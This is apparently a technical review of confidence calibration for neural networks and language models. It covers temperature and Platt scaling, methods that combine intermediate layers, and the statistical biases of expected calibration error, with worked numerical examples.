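Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, propose choosing the temperature T so that average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. The search is just as easy, because top-one confidence never falls as T decreases. It also requires less information, because one only needs to know whether each top answer was correct, not what the right answer was.

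This criterion is less sensitive to extreme errors. In the example with one wrong answer at a gap of 30, it gives a temperature of 3.75, not 7.3. According to Mattei and Loureiro, it performs about as well as NLL in practice and provably better on some synthetic tasks. (Their formula for it contains the probability of the correct label where top-one confidence should be. In the worked example, the printed condition would hold only in the limit as T approaches zero.)

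The criterion constrains only the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it would be satisfied even if half of a layer's answers were overconfident by 20 points and the other half underconfident by 20. It also has no solution when the layer makes no errors, or when its accuracy is below 1/K, the lowest confidence that any temperature can produce.

Other researchers minimise ECE directly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does this for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on two-option questions about latitude, and obtains a temperature of 3.3. Both this paper and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* cite Guo and colleagues for temperature scaling that minimises ECE. But Guo and colleagues minimised NLL and used ECE only to measure the result, so a study that reports using "temperature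 scaling" may have minimised either one.

Minimising ECE targets the number most studies report, but ECE jumps whenever a group of predictions moves from one bin to another. For example, two equal groups of two-option questions might have logit gaps of 2 and 1, and accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70 respectively. With bins of width 0.1, ECE is almost zero at T = 2.40, where both groups fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 and their errors cancel. At T = 2.47 the second group drops into the bin below, and ECE jumps from 0.004 to 0.096. Different bin edges would put the jump elsewhere and could change which temperature minimises ECE.

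NLL has no bins, so it changes smoothly with temperature, and its minimum here is at T = 3.03. Neither temperature works well, because the less accurate group has the higher confidence at both, but the NLL optimum doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of bins. Khalifa and colleagues mention smooth approximations to ECE, which would remove the jumps, and the Brier score, which penalises confident errors less severely than NLL.

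Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, train a small network to predict how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, based on how the model did on the solved examples in its prompt. A binary search then finds the temperature that gives the top answer this confidence, whereas the usual method fits the temperature first. The temperature differs from question to question and only determines how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. The method gave lower calibration error than their baseline, which fits one temperature per prompt by NLL on the solved examples. They applied it only to the model's output. Using it on an intermediate layer would require that layer's predictions on the solved examples, which the same forward pass provides.

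## What a single temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling never changes a layer's top candidate, so Phi-2's layer 28 answers 44.2 per cent of the MMLU science questions correctly at every temperature. A good temperature can lower the layer's average confidence to about 0.44.

This matters most when a simple fault in the read-out hides an answer that the layer already encodes. Suppose the correct option's logit should be 1 above the others on every four-option question, but the logit lens omits a constant term that would have lowered C's logit by 4. C then has the highest logit every time, and the layer's accuracy is 0.25. Subtracting 4 from C's logit would make every answer correct. Minimising NLL instead gives a temperature of about 4.9, which leaves C as the top answer on every question and lowers average confidence from 0.94 to 0.43, still far above the accuracy.

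Correcting this fault requires a separate offset for each candidate, or a learned vector like the one in the tuned lens. Either can change the top candidate, and so can change the accuracy.

### The order of the predictions

With two options, top-one confidence depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When a layer chooses between two options, a larger gap between their logits means higher confidence at every temperature, so scaling never changes how the layer's answers rank by confidence. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't change either. If the layer's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones before scaling, it won't do so afterwards.

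With more than two candidates, the order can change. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, a study mainly of when a network should stop computing, show this with three images and four classes:

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1, highest first | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
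| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.38, 0.30, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

From most to least confident, the order is A, B, C at T = 1. It becomes B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3.

At low temperatures, the runner-up matters most. Image A has two classes that are almost tied, so even T = 0.3 can't raise its confidence very far. In image B, the top class is twice as probable as each of the others, and at T = 0.3 that ratio grows to about 10. At high temperatures, all the candidates matter. With K candidates and a mean logit of z̄, confidence is then roughly

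c ≈ 1/K + (z_top − z̄) / (K T)

The distance from the top logit to the mean is 0.95 for image A, 0.62 for C and 0.52 for B, which gives the order at T = 3. Image A's two very unlikely classes pull its mean down, which increases its distance.

For the same reason, two predictions with equal confidence can have different confidences after scaling. For example, one prediction might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, and another might have 0.50 with the rest split equally among three alternatives. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.46 and 0.37, and at T = 0.5 they are 0.51 and 0.75.

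A fitted temperature can raise or lower the AUROC of a layer that chooses among four letters. Any improvement is a by-product, because fitting optimizes the probability of the correct candidate, not the order of the predictions. Recomputing AUROC after scaling is safer than assuming it hasn't changed.

### A minimum confidence of 1/K

With K candidates, no temperature can bring top-one confidence below 1/K. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For a layer with accuracy a below 1/K, this means

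ECE ≥ 1/K − a

A two-option layer that is right 40 per cent of the time will therefore have an ECE of at least 0.10 at any temperature. The limit matters less with four options, where Phi-2's layer 20, with an accuracy of 0.214, could get within 0.04 of perfect calibration. Over a whole vocabulary, the limit hardly matters because 1/K is practically zero.

A study of stated confidence shows how much error the limit can leave. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked small language models a question and then asked them to rate their own answer from 0 to 99. The ratings were far too high. Zhao and colleagues fitted several corrections on half of the labelled ratings and tested them on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions without answer options. These are the ECEs for two of the corrections:

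| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The arithmetic is the same for a stated rating as for a layer's read-out if we treat the rating as a choice between "right" and "wrong". A rating of 0.9 has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Dividing by a large T brings the log-odds close to zero and the confidence close to 0.5, but no lower. Qwen answered only about 20 per cent of the NQOpen questions correctly, so if nearly all its ratings start above 0.5, the smallest possible error is about 0.30, almost exactly the reported 0.304. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, but it also fits the MMLU result, where temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling.

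Platt scaling avoids the limit by adding a constant. John Platt introduced it in 1999 to turn the scores of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into probabilities. With s for the log-odds of the original confidence (which for two options is the logit gap), the corrected confidence is

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a s + b)))

The parameters a and b are fitted by minimising NLL, with "the answer is right" as the outcome to predict. If b = 0 and a = 1/T, this is temperature scaling. A negative b lowers all the log-odds, so confidence can fall below 0.5. For instance, if a layer's gap is 3 on every question and its accuracy is 0.4, a = 1 and b = −3.41 give a confidence of 0.4.

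The corrected confidence is a probability that the answer is right, and is no longer part of a distribution over the candidates. When a layer chooses between two options, a corrected confidence of 0.4 implies that the other option is right 60 per cent of the time, so switching answers would be better than reporting the 0.4. An open question has no single alternative to switch to, and a low confidence is useful as a warning.

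Zhao and colleagues also tested two more flexible methods. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the original confidence rises, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Both did worse than Platt scaling in all four settings, although histogram binning came close on NQOpen with Qwen (0.033 against 0.016). On MMLU, histogram binning raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. Overfitting is unlikely to be the cause with about 7,000 questions in each half, so the implementation may be at fault. The figures for temperature scaling are easier to trust because they agree with the arithmetic.

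Platt scaling keeps the order of the ratings as long as the slope a is positive. It can correct a model that is too confident on average, but because the order stays the same, it can't make the ratings better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

### Groups that need different corrections

An average can also hide that a layer is badly overconfident on some questions and nearly calibrated on others. Suppose a layer chooses between two options on two equally large groups of questions. In the first group, the logit gap is 4 and the accuracy is 0.6. In the second, the gap is 1 and the accuracy is 0.7. Before scaling, the layer's confidence is 0.98 on the first group and 0.73 on the second, so it is overconfident by 0.38 on the first and 0.03 on the second. The ECE is the average of these two errors, 0.21.

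Minimising NLL gives a temperature of about 6.9, and ECE falls to 0.10. The first group's confidence drops to 0.64, close to its accuracy. But the second group, which makes up half of the questions, was almost calibrated before scaling. Its confidence drops to 0.54, and its calibration error grows from 0.03 to 0.16. The first group is still more confident than the second, although it is less accurate.

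The same data show what other corrections would do:

| Correction | Confidence, first group | Confidence, second group | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| One temperature (6.9) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Platt scaling | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 |
| One temperature per group (9.9 and 1.2) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 |

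Isotonic regression can't lower confidence as the gap rises, so it gives both groups their joint accuracy of 0.65. Platt scaling fits both groups exactly, but only with a negative a (−0.15), which reverses the order of all the layer's predictions. That would be a strange correction for a real layer, and the fit is exact here only because there are two groups and two parameters.

If a third group had a gap of 4 and an accuracy of 0.9, no correction based on the gap alone could calibrate both it and the first group. Questions from the two groups would have the same confidence before correction, so they would have the same confidence after it.

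Sometimes the other information is easy to get. The final layer of the smaller Llama that Zhou and colleagues tested was far underconfident in Japanese and slightly overconfident in Yoruba. A program can detect the language of a question and use a temperature fitted to that language. Khan and Misri knew the type of each question and its number of options. The relevant groups are harder to find when they differ in something less visible, such as whether a question resembles a common misconception.

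### A fitted temperature on new data

A temperature is fitted to the relation between logit gaps and accuracy in the calibration set, and that relation may not hold elsewhere. When the difficulty of the questions changes, the temperature stays correct only if the logit gaps change by the right amount. In the earlier worked example, a two-option layer with a gap of 3 and an accuracy of 0.7 needed a temperature of 3.54. If accuracy on new questions is only 0.6, that temperature is still correct if the gap shrinks to 1.44, because confidence then also falls to 0.6. If the gap stays at 3, confidence stays at 0.70 and the layer is overconfident by 10 points.

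Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gives an example where they did not. The study tested a small model that takes both images and text, Qwen2-VL-2B, on photographs of food with four possible labels. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clean photographs and applied it without change to degraded ones. The fitted value was 0.50, which raises confidence. These were the effects on ECE:

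| Photographs | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Light JPEG compression | 0.107 | 0.002 |
| Rotated by 20 degrees | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Slightly dark | 0.103 | 0.007 |
| Very dark | 0.650 | 0.756 |

Accuracy was 0.99 on clean photographs and 0.22 on very dark ones, which is close to guessing. The confidence that the model stated in words averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.988, which is almost exactly the accuracy on clean photographs. On very dark ones, 0.87 becomes 0.978, although the model is wrong almost four times out of five.

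Ferdous attributes the failure to the near-constant confidence, since rescaling can't add information that the confidence lacks. This explains why scaling couldn't help, but not why it made calibration worse. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, which needed to be lowered on very dark photographs. Even a temperature fitted to the very dark photographs would have left an error of about 0.28, because treating the rating as a two-way choice keeps the confidence above 0.5.

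The model's internal confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in its answer, did little better there, falling by only 0.057 as accuracy fell by 0.77. Its AUROC was 0.92 on clean photographs, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence, but only 0.62 on very dark ones, with an interval that included 0.5. A confidence measure that works well on ordinary inputs can evidently fail on unusual ones, and no rescaling chosen in advance would reveal this.

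These results come from the model's output, not an intermediate layer, and each condition had only about 100 photographs. An accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs means one error, so the temperature may depend on one or two mistakes. With a constant confidence of 0.90, the temperature would be 0.48 at an accuracy of 0.99, 0.56 at an accuracy of 0.98, and zero if there were no errors.

Singh and colleagues found that when the writing style of news articles changed, accuracy fell but confidence stayed high. A temperature fitted to articles in their original style would not account for that drop in accuracy.

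Smaller changes in the data source do less damage to calibration. Khan and Misri's temperatures still lowered average ECE on a dataset left out of the fit, though by less than on questions from the datasets used for fitting. A few hundred labelled examples from the new source would be enough to refit the temperatures, but someone has to notice first that the source has changed.

### Adding information from other layers

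A layer's confidence describes only that layer, but how the answer developed across layers may better indicate whether it is right. Khalifa and colleagues point to studies of image networks in which every layer classified easy images correctly, but only the last layers did so for difficult ones. Subramani and colleagues similarly guess that a language model's answer may deserve more trust if it develops gradually over the second half of the network than if it changes sharply in the last few layers, even when the final probabilities are the same.

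Four methods use this kind of information. Khalifa and colleagues proposed layer-stack temperature scaling for image classifiers in 2022. Subramani and colleagues developed MICE (model-internal confidence estimators) for language models that call software tools. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduced EAGLE, which reads a model's rating of its own answer from several layers. Zhou and colleagues proposed LACE (the language-aware confidence ensemble) for questions in many languages.

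| Method | Information it combines | Use of labelled examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-stack scaling | logits from probes on many layers | to train the probes and fit one weight per layer | beats a temperature-scaled final layer |
| MICE | similarity of each layer's output to the final output, plus final confidence | to train a classifier | matches two other corrections on calibration and beats them on usefulness |
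| EAGLE | logits for a self-rating at the last k layers | to tune settings such as k | usually beats four uncorrected confidence measures |
| LACE | probabilities from selected layers | to select layers and fit a correction for each language | beats the unscaled final layer |

Only the result for layer-stack scaling directly answers whether other layers add anything that a temperature on the final layer can't provide.

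### Adding up logits

Layer-stack scaling takes a weighted sum of the logits from the probes and the final layer. The probes learn from the original training images. The weights can't be negative, and they start at 0 for every probe and 1 for the final layer. Khalifa and colleagues then fit them on the held-out tenth of the training images, the same calibration set they used for ordinary temperature scaling.

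The two groups of questions from before show how a second layer can help. The final layer has gaps of 4 and 1 in favour of its answers. Suppose an earlier layer prefers the other option by 3 in the first group and agrees with the final layer by 1 in the second. With a weight of 0.421 on the final layer and 0.426 on the earlier one, the combined gaps are

0.421 × 4 − 0.426 × 3 = 0.41

0.421 × 1 + 0.426 × 1 = 0.85

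These correspond to confidences of 0.60 and 0.70, which are exactly right. The top answers haven't changed, but the disagreement between layers revealed the group in which the final layer was too confident. If the earlier layer had agreed equally strongly in both groups, the method would have had much less information for telling them apart.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ECE was 0.060 with temperature scaling and 0.023 with layer-stack scaling. NLL fell from 1.156 to 1.039, and accuracy rose from 0.738 to 0.745. Layer-stack scaling had a greater advantage on images that Khalifa and colleagues had corrupted with noise, blur or compression, particularly when the corruption was severe. Running the probes added less than 0.7 per cent to the computation.

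Khalifa and colleagues also prove that, with enough held-out data, layer-stack scaling is unlikely to do noticeably worse than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling is one possible set of weights, so the best set is at least as good. The guarantee covers the loss used in the fit, such as NLL, and assumes that new images resemble the held-out ones. It doesn't cover ECE or corrupted images, for which the evidence is experimental.

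The evidence for the improvement in ECE is less consistent on images in 100 classes, where one statistical test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁹ and another gave 0.148. The first test compared the methods across every network, type of corruption, severity and random seed. Many of those comparisons share a network or the same underlying images, so they aren't independent, and the tiny p-value overstates the evidence. On ImageNet, both tests supported the improvement.

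EAGLE also adds up logits, but it doesn't learn how much weight each layer deserves. The model first answers a question, and a second prompt then asks how likely the answer is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 9. At the position where the rating should come next, EAGLE applies the unembedding matrix to each of the last k layers and averages their logits. It applies softmax to the ten digits alone and takes the average rating under the resulting probabilities:

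rating = Σ_s s × p(s), for s from 0 to 9

Dividing by 9 puts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose only the digits 9 and 2 have appreciable probability. The final layer favours 9 by 3 logits, and the layer before it favours 2 by 1 logit. Taking the final layer's most probable digit gives a confidence of 1, while taking its average rating gives 0.96. Averaging the two layers' logits before computing the average rating reduces the lead of 9 over 2 to 1 logit and the confidence to 0.79.

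Xiao and colleagues compared EAGLE with four other measures, including agreement among repeated answers and the model's probability that its answer is true. They used trivia questions, school maths problems and MMLU. For each model, the table gives the best average result among the four other measures first and EAGLE's second:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.126 → 0.032 | 0.605 → 0.616 |
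| Llama 3 70B | 0.090 → 0.031 | 0.602 → 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 → 0.140 | 0.688 → 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.124 → 0.062 | 0.578 → 0.648 |

EAGLE didn't always have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). On maths problems with the smaller Llama, its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.063 for a measure that weights the answer's tokens by attention.

For the two smaller models, ECE improved considerably but AUROC hardly improved. Temperature scaling could produce much the same pattern. If half of the averaged layers give every digit the same logit, averaging halves the gaps between the digits' logits, as T = 2 would. Some of EAGLE's advantage may therefore come from softer probabilities rather than from information in the earlier layers. The larger Qwen's gain of 0.07 in AUROC is harder to explain this way. Adding a temperature-scaled rating from the final layer to the comparison would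 show how much of the improvement depends on other layers.

Confidence can be almost perfectly calibrated as measured by ECE and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. For the smaller Llama on MMLU, EAGLE's ECE was only 0.004, but its AUROC was 0.551.

### Choosing layers for each language

LACE averages probabilities instead of logits. For each language, it selects every layer whose ECE is lower than the final layer's and averages the distributions from those layers. With G_k for the layers selected for language k, the combined distribution is

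p = (1 / |G_k|) Σ_l p_l, summed over the layers in G_k

A correction fitted to that language, such as temperature scaling, comes last. The answer is still the final layer's, so accuracy doesn't change.

LACE selects layers without changing the model's weights, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the selection training-free. But it still needs questions with known answers in every language, both to measure each layer's ECE and to fit the correction, including in languages where such questions are likely to be scarce. The formula also doesn't cover cases like Llama's in English, where ECE fell steadily to the last layer. No layer would qualify, so the average would have nothing to include. The obvious solution is to use the final layer alone.

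Zhou and colleagues report that three ways of using intermediate layers (one best layer, a shared set of layers, and LACE) improved calibration across all their models, and that temperature scaling improved LACE further. The second result doesn't show that LACE with temperature scaling is better calibrated than the final layer with its own temperature for each language. That is the fairest comparison, because much of LACE's benefit could come from bringing average confidence closer to accuracy, which a temperature on the final layer can also do.

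The best evidence that earlier layers offer something temperature scaling does not still comes from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where using a single earlier layer raised AUROC by almost 0.2. A temperature can somewhat change how four-option predictions rank by confidence, but a change that large would be surprising.

### Comparing the layers' outputs

MICE uses the intermediate layers as evidence about the final answer instead of combining their probabilities. The language model writes a command for a software tool, such as a request for a weather forecast. At each earlier layer, the logit lens gives the top token at every position, which produces a rough version of the command. A separate language model scores how similar each rough version is to the final one. MICE takes as input these similarity scores, 31 for a 32-layer model, and the product of the final layer's token probabilities,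 excluding tokens that only provide formatting.

To predict from these inputs whether the command was correct, Subramani and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used 1,500 labelled commands for training, 750 for choosing settings and another 750 for testing. They compared MICE with two corrections that use only the final confidence: histogram binning and a smoothed version of it called kernel regression.

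All of these methods were well calibrated. For Llama-3-8B, a smoothed form of ECE was 0.184 without correction, 0.041 with histogram binning, 0.039 with kernel regression, and 0.037 and 0.040 with the two versions of MICE. The four corrected scores did not differ significantly, so using extra layers did not significantly improve calibration over a good correction of the final confidence.

The random forest helped with deciding when to run a command. Subramani and colleagues gave 1 point for running a correct command, nothing for running none, and a penalty for running a wrong one. With a penalty of 1 point, running a command raises the expected score when its probability of being correct is above 0.5. The random forest then scored 0.100 points per command, against 0.033 with histogram binning and 0.027 with kernel regression. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 0.9, and the random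 forest scored 0.024 while the other two scored 0, the same as never running a command. With a penalty of one ninth of a point, almost every command is worth running, and the three methods tied.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the layers. Logistic regression performed about as well with the final confidence as its only input as it did with the layers included. The confidence-only version is Platt scaling with a small penalty on large weights. The random forest benefited from the layers, especially those in the second half of the network. But a random forest does poorly with confidence as its only input, so removing the layers exaggerates their value. The forest's advantage over kernel regression is a better guide to that value. Subramani and colleagues didn't include temperature scaling, but it would be unlikely to do much better than the two corrections they tried, because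 applying a temperature to the final confidence would keep the commands in the same order.

MICE also needs a reasonable amount of data. Kernel regression did better with 150 training examples or fewer, but the random forest trained on 300 did better than kernel regression trained on all 1,500.

The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tools. Subramani and colleagues retrained MICE with each of the dataset's 50 tools left out in turn, then tested each version on the missing tool. For Llama-3-8B, the random forest's calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.065, and its score at the 9-point penalty fell from 0.024 to −0.016. Overall, MICE did about as well on tools it had never seen as histogram binning and kernel regression did after training on all 50.

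## What expected calibration error shows and hides

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the MMLU science questions, with the true answer as the target, Phi-2's ECE was 33 percentage points at layer 28 and 6 at the final layer. If fitting a temperature lowers ECE on separate test questions, it has closed some of that gap.

For a given read-out, candidate set, target and set of questions, a large ECE from several thousand predictions is good evidence that the confidence is miscalibrated. A small ECE is weaker evidence that the confidence is well calibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. ECE can even be zero when the confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

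### Errors inside a bin

Bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of predictions. The choice matters most when many predictions have similar confidences. Phi-2's layer 22 had an average confidence of 0.963, so at least 63 per cent of its predictions must have had confidences above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins would put all of these into one bin, while ten equal-count bins would spread them over six or more.

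A wide bin can hide calibration errors. Suppose 50 predictions have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.70, and another 50 have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 1. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. If the bin were split at 0.85, each of the two new bins would have a gap of 0.12.

With unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but can't add to it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* by comparing binned ECE with the exact calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at every confidence value. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the exact error is at least 0.49. When they recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling, its measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that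 with finer bins. But finer bins also contain fewer predictions, and the extra noise pushes the estimate up.

### The upward bias of small samples

Noise raises ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. Take a bin of 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated layer, all with a confidence of 0.7. About 70 will be right, but the number varies by chance. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) treats a bin's accuracy as approximately normal with variance p(1 − p)/n, which gives a standard deviation of

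√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.0458

The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is on average √(2/π) = 0.798 times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is

0.798 × 0.0458 = 0.037

The layer is perfectly calibrated, yet its measured gap averages almost 4 percentage points. Ten such bins would still give an ECE of about 0.037, because absolute gaps don't cancel across bins. The expected gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of predictions in the bin, so it falls to 0.012 with 1,000 predictions and 0.004 with 10,000.

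Some of the smallest ECEs in the study of real and fake news are no larger than a perfectly calibrated model could easily get by chance. With two options, confidence mostly lies between 0.5 and 1, so about five of ten equal-width bins are in use. For 1,500 LUN articles spread evenly over five bins, at Llama's accuracy of 0.869, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.016, which is what Singh and colleagues report. For the 90 PolitiFact articles, at an accuracy of 0.744, chance would give 0.08, and Mistral's reported ECE was 0.075. An uneven spread over the bins would lower both chance figures somewhat.

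The bias is greatest where the true error is smallest. If the true gap in the bin of 100 predictions were 0.2, chance would lower the measured gap about as often as it raised it, but when the true gap is zero, chance can only raise it. ECE therefore tends to understate how much temperature scaling improves a badly overconfident layer, because the bias adds little to the layer's ECE before the correction and more after it.

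Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial predictions from the curves, and compared the estimates with the known true error. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets. In a separate simulation, detecting a true error of 2 per cent took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500 only errors above 10 per cent were reliably detectable. (They squared the gaps before averaging and then took the square root, so these thresholds don't carry over exactly to ordinary ECE.)

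The bias can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong correction. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose between temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. This gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while a less biased measure gave the same choice for seven.

### Ranking layers by ECE

Small differences in ECE can favour the less informative of two layers. For example, two perfectly calibrated layers might both answer 1,000 two-option questions with an accuracy of 0.75. The constant layer has a confidence of 0.75 on every question. The varied layer has confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 on 200 questions each, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence.

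With ten equal-width bins, the constant layer fills one bin and the varied layer fills five. Their expected ECEs due to chance are 0.011 and 0.022, so the constant layer looks twice as well calibrated, although its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. With five equal-count bins, the expected ECEs are 0.024 and 0.022, so the constant layer no longer looks better calibrated.

With a thousand questions, an ECE difference of one or two percentage points is too small to rank two well-calibrated layers. Even with 3,000 questions in ten bins, chance can add about 0.02 (two points) to ECE, which is about the size of the final-layer ECEs that Joshi and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B (0.016 to 0.028). Phi-2's fall of 27 points in the late layers is far larger than this chance contribution.

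A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference in ECE between two layers depends on the particular questions in the test set. Each repetition draws as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and computes both layers' ECEs on them. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form an interval, and if it includes zero, the ranking is uncertain. Using the same questions for both layers removes much of the noise, because a question hard for one layer is usually hard for the other. Pairing doesn't remove a bias that differs between the layers, as in the example of the constant and varied layers.

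The bootstrap can mislead for a single layer's ECE because each resample adds noise to accuracies that are already noisy. In the bin of 100 predictions, the expected gap rises from 0.037 in the original data to 0.052 in the resamples. An interval made from the resamples can lie entirely above the original estimate. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses 1,000 paired resamples for its smooth version of ECE and notes that the intervals need not contain the reported value. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead derives an interval from a bias-corrected estimate whose distribution is approximately normal in large samples.

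A resample should keep related questions together, such as all the questions about one reading passage or all versions of one news article. Treating them as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

### Estimates with less bias

One remedy is to square the gaps and subtract the amount that chance adds on average. With n_m predictions in bin B_m, the corrected squared gap is

(conf(B_m) − acc(B_m))² − acc(B_m) × (1 − acc(B_m)) / (n_m − 1)

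In a bin of 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.74, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0019, so the corrected estimate is slightly negative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that corrected estimates can fall below zero and that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. Weather forecasters were already using the correction, according to *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020). Kumar and colleagues prove that it also reduces the number of predictions needed, which grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it.

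Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements on language models.

ECE-sweep assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this by the way classifiers learn, but training doesn't directly shape the logit-lens read-out of an intermediate layer. In the earlier example with two groups of questions, a single temperature left the less accurate group with the higher confidence. ECE-sweep would stop at one bin in that case and give an error of 0.06, although the actual ECE is 0.10.

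Subramani and colleagues used smooth ECE, which estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from all the predictions instead of sorting them into bins. It gives the most weight to predictions whose confidence is closest to that level.

No method can recover the exact calibration error from data alone. If every prediction has a slightly different confidence, there is only one outcome at each value, and the true accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring values without the data showing it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves that if a model's confidences cover an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator of the squared calibration error there are cases in which its average is wrong by nearly 0.125 or more, however large the sample. A useful estimator therefore has to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

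Their own measure, rankECE, sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − c_i)(y_(i+1) − c_(i+1))

Here c_i is the i-th confidence in the sorted list, and y_i is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a calibrated layer, the positive and negative products average out to zero. If the layer is overconfident by 0.2 at some confidence level, both errors average −0.2 there and their product averages 0.04, which is the squared gap. The expected value of rankECE is never above the true squared error and is at most (V + 1)/n below it, where V is the total amount by which the signed gap rises and falls along the confidence scale.

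Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, turn the estimate into a prediction problem. They fit a flexible correction to part of the data, then use it on the rest only to judge whether each confidence is too high or too low. When the judgement is "too high", the prediction scores its confidence minus its outcome, and when it is "too low", the outcome minus the confidence. If every judgement is right, the expected score is the exact calibration error, and mistakes can only lower it. In the worked example with a logit gap of 3, every confidence is too high, so the average score equals the layer's ECE:

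0.7 × (0.953 − 1) + 0.3 × (0.953 − 0) = 0.253

Berta and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial tasks built from real classifiers, where they knew the true calibration error. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for predictions with two outcomes, such as whether a model's top answer is right or wrong. It tends to underestimate the error, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it on small samples, so reporting both gives a rough idea of where the true error lies.

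### What an exact ECE leaves out

Even an exact ECE doesn't show whether a layer is overconfident or underconfident. Berta and colleagues can split their estimate into the part due to each, which is useful when a layer is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others.

ECE for top-one confidence also ignores how probability is divided among the other options. If a layer gives its top option a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 may belong to one other option or be spread over three, and ECE is the same in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the runner-up or average the probabilities of several layers. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis with a 50 per cent chance of a benign tumour and a 10 per cent chance of an aggressive cancer, where the smaller probability needs to be accurate too. In two studies they cite, temperature scaling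 calibrated the top prediction better than a correction with separate parameters for each class, but did worse when calibration was measured for each class separately.

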